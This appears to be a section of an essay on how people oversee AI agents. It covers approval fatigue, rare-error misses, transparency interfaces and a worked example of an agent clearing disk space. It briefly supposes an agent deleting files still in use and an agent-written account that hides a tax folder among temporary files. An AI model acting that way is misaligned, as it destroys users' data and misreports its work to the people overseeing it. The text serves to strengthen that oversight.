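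In early 2026, Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies that tested more directly how well people find errors made by an agent that operates a computer. People found ordinary traces cumbersome to check. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

The older work's main warning, that a better display can raise people's confidence without raising their accuracy, therefore seems to carry over to agents. It is also consistent with a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The evidence on agents is still thin, because the studies were short and none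 followed employees who had supervised the same agent for months and grown used to its requests.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they act. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue (the habit of accepting such requests without reading them) and automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine) as main risks of this arrangement, but offers no measurements.

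Suppose an agent sends an employee 100 approval requests a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. She would see a harmful request about once every ten working days. Reading each request carefully for 15 seconds would take her 25 minutes a day and almost never change her decision to approve.

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when it was in half the images, and 30% of the time when it was in one image in a hundred. If the same applies to approvals, supervisors will miss a larger share of an agent's mistakes as the agent becomes more reliable.

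The design of a warning can affect whether people heed it. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. The browsers had different users and did not always issue warnings in the same situations, so design may not explain the whole gap. But people stopped at most of Firefox's warnings, so ignoring warnings isn't inevitable.

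Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Users may be approving requests out of fatigue, or 93% of the requests may have deserved approval. A company could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that employees should refuse, just as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. The share of fake requests refused would directly measure how reliably employees catch requests they shouldn't approve.

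An earlier Anthropic study, "Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice" (February 2026), looked at how supervision changes with experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

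Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and it may be a better use of attention. But part of the increase could occur because people who approve each action can refuse it beforehand, so they have less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also be more skilled than those who leave. The figures also don't measure how many mistakes each group missed.

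Watching an AI agent helps only if there is time to react. A programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. But if the agent deletes a folder that has no backup, the folder may be gone before she has finished reading the command.

### Proposed interfaces

If people can read only a few requests carefully, the interface has to choose which ones to show. The most obvious rule is to ask only about actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's February study estimated that about 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible. Under this rule, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would make about eight requests instead of hundreds. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions.

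Yocco's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* sorts an agent's actions by their impact and whether they can be undone. Before a high-impact action that can't be undone, such as deleting a server, the agent should stop, explain what it intends to do and wait for permission. If the action can be undone, the agent can go ahead, notify the user and offer an undo button. Minor actions need only a brief message or a log entry.

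Someone still has to classify the actions, and this is easy to get wrong. The article's table lists sending a draft to a client as an example of a reversible action and archiving an email as an irreversible one. Most people would swap them, because an archived email is easy to retrieve and a sent one isn't. A company that copied the table would let its agent send drafts to clients and notify the employee only afterwards.

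Yocco, who studies users at the software company ServiceNow, proposes a "Decision Node Audit" for deciding what else to display. Designers, engineers and someone who knows the subject map every step of the system's work. They mark the points where it makes a best guess instead of following a fixed rule, find out what it compares at each point, and write a plain message for the user. For example, in a procurement tool that checked suppliers' contracts for risks, "Reviewing contracts" became "Liability clause varies from standard template. Analyzing risk level."

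The evidence consists of cases from Yocco's own practice. An insurance company's system logged more than 50 events for each accident claim. After an audit, it showed customers three steps, such as checking the photos of the damage. He reports that this restored their confidence. But the same messages would be just as reassuring if the system had misjudged the damage, and he doesn't report whether customers noticed more errors. The method also suits a system with a fixed sequence of steps better than an agent that chooses its own, because nobody can map all of the agent's possible steps in advance.

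In *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)*, Yocco reports that busy professionals tend to ignore progress displays and judge only the result. If a salesperson expects an insurance premium of $500 to $600 and the system returns $550, she accepts it at once. If it returns $900, she wants to know why, but she can't check an explanation that disappeared with the progress bar. Yocco recommends checklists that show the current step, logs that users can expand, and a lasting record of how the system reached its result.

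This is a good argument for keeping the record, but a user like this will open it only when a result surprises her. If the correct premium was $590, a result of $550 won't surprise her, so she will never discover the error.

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record called the Minimal Explanation Packet. For each decision, it would contain a summary of the agent's plan and the alternatives it rejected, references to its sources, its tool calls and their results, any rules it triggered, and timestamped signatures. Software would check the packet before releasing the decision. If a signature was missing, or the plan didn't match the trace of the agent's actions closely enough, the software would alert a person and reverse those actions.

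An auditor would find this useful, but an employee would struggle to understand the sample packet, which is mostly identifiers and codes. Raza and colleagues intend the same record to produce a plain summary for the employee and full evidence for the auditor, but they have not tested either version with users. The check also comes too late to stop an irreversible action, unless the software runs it before the tool call instead of before the final result.

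Icons take the opposite approach and give everyone the same few facts. Lindley, Akmal and colleagues (2020), in *Researching AI Legibility through Design*, found that existing symbols for AI were mostly brains and robots, which tell people little about what a product does. They designed symbols, partly inspired by laundry labels, for six things:

- whether AI is present
- whether it runs on the device or elsewhere
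- whether it learns from use
- where its training data came from
- what type of data that was
- how much its operator gains from the user's activity

The researchers did not test whether people understand the symbols. A label like this could show a user that an assistant sends her data to another company's servers, but none of the six symbols would show that it can delete her files. The set would need new symbols for what an agent is allowed to do, and even those would help her only before the task starts.

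### Clearing disk space

An employee whose laptop is almost full tells an agent to free 50 gigabytes by getting rid of old files. Syed and colleagues give an example of how agents go wrong in which an agent with a similar instruction deletes files still in use because they match the word "old".

This agent finds 23 gigabytes of temporary files and 16 gigabytes of installers for programs she already has. That makes 39 gigabytes, so it needs 11 more. It also finds a 12-gigabyte folder called "Tax_old", which holds 3,140 scanned receipts. She last opened the folder in January, and there is no backup.

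| Display | What she sees | What she is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, before the deletion | Thousands of lines with the path and size of every file | Scroll for a while and approve |
| Bare result, after the deletion | "Done. 51 GB freed." | Carry on working, and miss the folder next January |
| Selective account, before the deletion | 39 GB of temporary files and installers that the computer can replace. 12 GB in "Tax_old": 3,140 receipts, last opened in January, no backup. Delete, move or keep? | Recognise the folder and keep it |

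The full log contains everything she needs, but the receipts take up 3,140 lines that look much like the rest. A technician investigating later what happened would want this log. The bare result is true, and if she checks the free space, all will seem well.

In the selective account, the agent asks her whether the receipts matter, which she knows and it doesn't. Nobody has tested these three displays against each other, but the third applies the lesson of the apartment experiments, where pointing out the odd case helped people more than showing them the whole formula. Before showing her the list, the program could also ask which folders she must keep, so that the agent's answer doesn't influence hers.

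If the agent writes the account itself, the account can mislead her, for example by listing the tax folder under temporary files, so ordinary code in the harness should supply the facts. That code can look up when she last opened a folder and whether a backup exists, and require her approval for anything outside a fixed list of temporary folders.

Undo conflicts with the task here, though it seems like the simplest safeguard. If the agent moves the tax folder to the laptop's recycle bin, she can get it back, but its 12 gigabytes stay on the disk until the bin is emptied, and then she can no longer undo the deletion. The agent could copy the folder to an external drive and check the copy before deleting the original, or she could settle for 39 gigabytes.

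### What can people without technical skill check?

The employee can check things she knows from her own work, such as whether she still needs the tax receipts, whether a hotel charge is for a trip she took, and whether an email is going to the right client. She can also tell whether the agent is doing something she didn't ask for, as long as the display describes the action in terms of her files, money and messages rather than commands.

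A command that deletes every file matching a pattern is much harder for her to judge, because its effect depends on what is on the disk. Before running the command, the harness can work out which folders it would remove and show them to her. She also can't be expected to tell whether a log is complete, whether a script is secure or whether a web page contained hidden instructions. She can't settle these questions by reading the agent's written reasoning, since it may omit what influenced the agent.

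A person's own knowledge limits how much a display can help them oversee an AI. In the meal experiment, people working without AI identified the right ingredient only about half the time on meals where the AI's advice was wrong. Making people think before they saw the advice could help them use what they knew, but it couldn't teach them which foods contain carbohydrates. A display can overcome this limit only by giving people evidence they can check, such as a source or the date a file was last opened.

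When an agent asks an accountant for permission to run a script with administrator rights, she will probably approve it, because refusing would stop her work and she has no basis for objecting. The company's records will then contain an approval from someone who couldn't have known what she was approving. Requests like this should go to a technician, or the harness should block the action regardless of her answer.
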